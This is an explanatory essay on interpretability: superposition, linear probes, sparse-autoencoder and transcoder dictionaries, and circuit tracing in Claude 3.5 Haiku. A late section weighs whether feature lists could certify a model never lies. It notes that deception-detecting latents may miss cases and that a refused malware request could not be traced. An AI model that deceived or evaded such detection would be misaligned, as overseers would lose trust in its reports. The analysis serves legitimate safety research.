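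Under Shi and colleagues' more precise definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a chosen type can recover each feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. Whether features meet this definition can depend on the type of decoder. In the earlier example of two rare features stored in one number, with a tolerance of 5% of the variance, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features, but a linear decoder recovers neither.

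This definition starts from a given list of features, so it doesn't determine whether "blue" or "blue square" is a feature. The nine combinations satisfy it. The directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and we can recover the "blue square" value exactly by adding the blue and square components, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. The layer is therefore in superposition relative to the list of nine but not the list of six. We can't say how many features it has until we decide how finely to divide them.

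Comparisons between networks can still be informative. Bereska and colleagues divide their count of effective features by the number of neurons and compare networks analyzed with the same settings. In small networks, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) reduced the count by up to half. The absolute numbers are much less certain. For one layer of Pythia-70M, the paper reports 5,600 effective features in its text and 10,000 in a caption.

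However, using the same settings doesn't guarantee the same level of detail. If one network's activations are twice as large as another's, the squared errors are four times as large but the L1 penalty only doubles. The same λ is then half as strong relative to the error, which allows more splitting. Researchers should put the activations on a common scale first. A difference that persists across several values of λ is also more convincing than one found at only one.

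### Which properties are linear

A researcher can test the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, without an SAE. They can train a linear probe on labeled examples of a concept, check it on new examples, and then intervene on the direction to see whether the network uses it.

This claim can fail. In the color and shape network, no linear probe can detect objects that are blue or square but not both. A linear probe's score for an object is a number for its color plus a number for its shape, so these two totals are always equal:

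score(blue square) + score(red circle) = score(blue circle) + score(red square)

The probe would have to put both objects on the left below its threshold and both on the right above it, which is impossible. This result depends only on the activations, so changing the dictionary can't affect it.

Passing the test doesn't show that the network has a separate unit for a feature. A linear probe can detect blue squares perfectly in a network that has no such unit, because their blue and square components add up to 2, while those of any other object add up to at most 1. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from the feature being present in the activations to it explaining the network's computation, and they put a successful probe near the lower end.

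The stronger claim is that everything a network represents is a sum of feature directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, and that even their examples of nonlinear representations could count as linear "with more exotic features". In the extreme case, a researcher could define a separate feature for every activation in a data set, with that activation as its direction, so that every activation would be a sum with one term. Evidence can therefore count against the claim only if the claim limits the features allowed, for example by capping the number of directions and the number of features active at once.

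### The same feature in two networks

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, an idea known as universality. Their examples came from vision networks, where they could compare individual neurons that detect curves. Comparing dictionaries first requires deciding when two latents represent the same feature.

Suppose two identical networks represent colors and shapes separately, and a researcher trains a six-latent SAE on one and a nine-latent SAE on the other. If all nine kinds of object are equally common, the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5, and no other pair across the two SAEs has a higher one, so the networks would seem to share few features. Conversely, two nine-latent SAEs could match perfectly even if only one of the networks had units for the combinations.

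Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their latents. If SAEs for two different networks matched at about the same rate by a comparable measure, the unmatched latents would not be evidence that the networks had different features.

Another approach is to look for a rule that translates one dictionary's activations into the other's. In the example, adding the activations of the three blue combinations and dividing by √2 gives the activation of "blue". The ReLU formula above gives the activation of "blue square" from those of "blue" and "square". Universality would then mean that a simple rule connects the two networks. The rule has to be simple because a sufficiently flexible one could translate between networks with little in common except the text they process.

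### Circuits and hand-made groups

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a part of a network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Changing the dictionary therefore changes both the nodes and the edges.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a network's feedforward layers from their input. For a single prompt, an attribution graph shows how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. The edge from one latent to a later one equals the first latent's activation multiplied by the weight between them.

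*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Each step in the published diagram is a supernode, a set of related latents that the researchers grouped by hand.

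Ameisen and colleagues explain why they need these groups using the example of a model that abbreviates the fictional National Digital Analytics Group as "DAG". Three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three activate the same later latents. They tried several automatic ways to form groups, but none produced all the groups they needed. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, groups latents by how they respond to a set of test prompts, but the method has not yet been tested causally.

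Grouping latents can undo a simple split. Suppose a single "Texas" latent has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 to an "Austin" latent, so the edge between them is 3. In a larger dictionary, three latents with the same direction and activations of 3, 2 and 1 have edges of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which also add up to 3. Without grouping, a researcher who removed only the strongest of the three would see half the effect, and a rule that dropped edges below 1.2 would delete two of them.

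Grouping can't recover a step that a dictionary has merged into one latent. If a latent represented "Dallas, in Texas", the graph would no longer show the step from the city to the state. The type of transcoder also affects which steps the graph shows. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents. Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to every later layer, replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but it hides how latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another across layers.

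### One claim in two dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No latent was active on all twelve, and latents seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. To see what this means for a claim about a circuit, suppose a small dictionary has one latent active on all twelve prompts, while a large one has three that are each active on four. Suppose also that all these latents share a direction that makes "during" more likely, and that the model needs this direction to produce the word.

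| Claim | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One latent is active on all twelve prompts | True | False |
| Removing a single latent prevents "during" on all twelve | True | False |
| Every prompt has an active latent that promotes "during" | True | True |
| Removing the shared direction prevents "during" on all twelve | True | True |

The statement "a 'say during' feature makes the model say 'during'" could mean any of these four claims, and only the last two hold in both dictionaries. Neither dictionary establishes whether the model has one mechanism or three. To find out, researchers would have to test whether different parts of the network activate the three latents and whether later layers process them differently.

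The experiments on the Dallas prompt support a claim about a group of latents. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of changing them. When they suppressed the Dallas latents in the original model, the Texas latents became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that information about the state influences the answer, however many latents represent it.

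The evidence is weaker on exactly which latents belong in the Texas group. The swap might still work if the group included latents that contribute nothing or that represent something else about Texas. Repeating the swap with groups from another dictionary would show whether the result depends on the researchers' choices. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse, because they usually change whole groups at once and report the layers where the effect is largest. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

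### Why safety guarantees need the whole list

Paulo and Belrose describe a hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. This check requires a complete list, because one missing feature could make its conclusion false. The other principles don't require a complete list. A researcher can show that a concept has a direction by finding it, and can explain part of a circuit without knowing the rest of the network.

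Lindsey and colleagues' work on poetry shows how hard it is to interpret a missing latent. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, latents for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" were sometimes active before the model began the line. The researchers found such latents in about half the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the dictionary may have lacked the right latents. Failing to find a latent for planned deception would leave the same uncertainty.

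Dictionaries may also be least complete on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were reconstruction errors rather than latents, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal.

Combining many dictionaries might not complete the list. If the share of latents found in only one run levels off above zero, as it seemed to in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, each new run would add more latents. Researchers would also need to know what each latent does in every context and in combination with others, and 30 million latents form about 450 trillion pairs.

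An incomplete list can still be useful for safety, since a latent that reliably fires on some kinds of deception can flag them. But when it doesn't fire, that isn't evidence of honesty unless researchers have measured how much deception it misses.

### Claims that don't depend on one dictionary

Researchers can make a claim about features less dependent on the choice of dictionary by restricting it to stable latents. For example, they could report how often SAEs with different seeds, sizes and sparsity rules learn a latent for percentages, instead of saying that a network has a feature for percentages. Bereska and colleagues suggest counting only features that separate from one another at several dictionary sizes, and treating latents that always fire together as one feature. But this rule would miss many known splits. Latents for commas and periods fire on different tokens, so the rule would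 count them separately even if the network treated all punctuation alike.

Claims about subspaces avoid choosing individual latents altogether. Let the columns of a matrix V be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span a subspace. Removing the subspace from an activation x leaves

x − VVᵀx

If another dictionary describes the same subspace with rotated directions VR, where R is a rotation, then VR(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ. The projection onto the subspace is the same, so a claim about the effect of removing the subspace holds for both dictionaries. But removing a large subspace will disrupt almost any behavior, so the claim should include the number of dimensions and a comparison with random subspaces of the same size.

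When a property varies continuously, a researcher can instead make claims about the manifold, such as how its points are ordered and what effect moving between them has. These claims don't depend on how many latents cover the manifold. Researchers still need to test them between the known points, because the weekdays in Llama turned out to be seven clusters arranged around a circle.

A fourth option is to replace the number of features with a curve that shows the smallest possible error for each description length. Suppose a description specifies one of m directions, which takes log₂ m bits, ignoring the bits needed for its strength. For points spread evenly around a circle, each extra bit doubles the number of directions and so cuts the worst squared error to about a quarter. For eight separate points, 3 bits are enough to bring the error to zero. A sharp bend in the curve is therefore evidence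 of a natural number of units, while a steady decline suggests there isn't one.

The best possible curve depends on the activations and the measure of error, but not on any particular dictionary. Each SAE gives one point on or above the curve. The strong claim about linearity then becomes the claim that sums of directions come close to the best curve. A researcher could refute it by finding a much shorter nonlinear description with the same error. Nobody knows the best curve for a language model, so comparisons can only show that one description is better than another. The choice of error measure also matters, since a small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the model's predictions.

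### Units that are relative to a scale

Even if features exist only relative to a level of detail, they could still be good scientific units. Temperature, for example, is a property of a gas but not of a single molecule. Biologists disagree about how finely to divide populations into species, but they still use species to make predictions.

Williams and colleagues think that the best decomposition of a network may depend on the purpose. They cite causal abstraction, a framework for relating detailed and simplified descriptions of the same system. Changing a variable in the simplified description should predict the effect of making the corresponding change in the network. For the Dallas prompt, a simplified description has one variable for the state. Changing it from Texas to California predicts the answer "Sacramento", which the network gave when the researchers swapped the latents.

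Temperature meets further requirements that features don't yet meet. Mercury and electrical thermometers agree closely, but two SAEs with the same dictionary size and different seeds can learn different latents, so dictionary size doesn't define a scale in the way that temperature requires. Physicists can also calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules, but there is no general rule for calculating the latents of a small dictionary from those of a large one. Grouping the narrower latents won't always work, because of composition.

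Units at a given scale should also let people ignore finer details when making the predictions they want to make. Many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature and pressure, and an engineer doesn't need to know which one is present. For the "Digital" group, moving activity from one of the three latents to another, while keeping their total contribution to the initial D the same, should leave "DAG" as the answer. If the answer changed, the three latents would not be a single unit even for this prompt.
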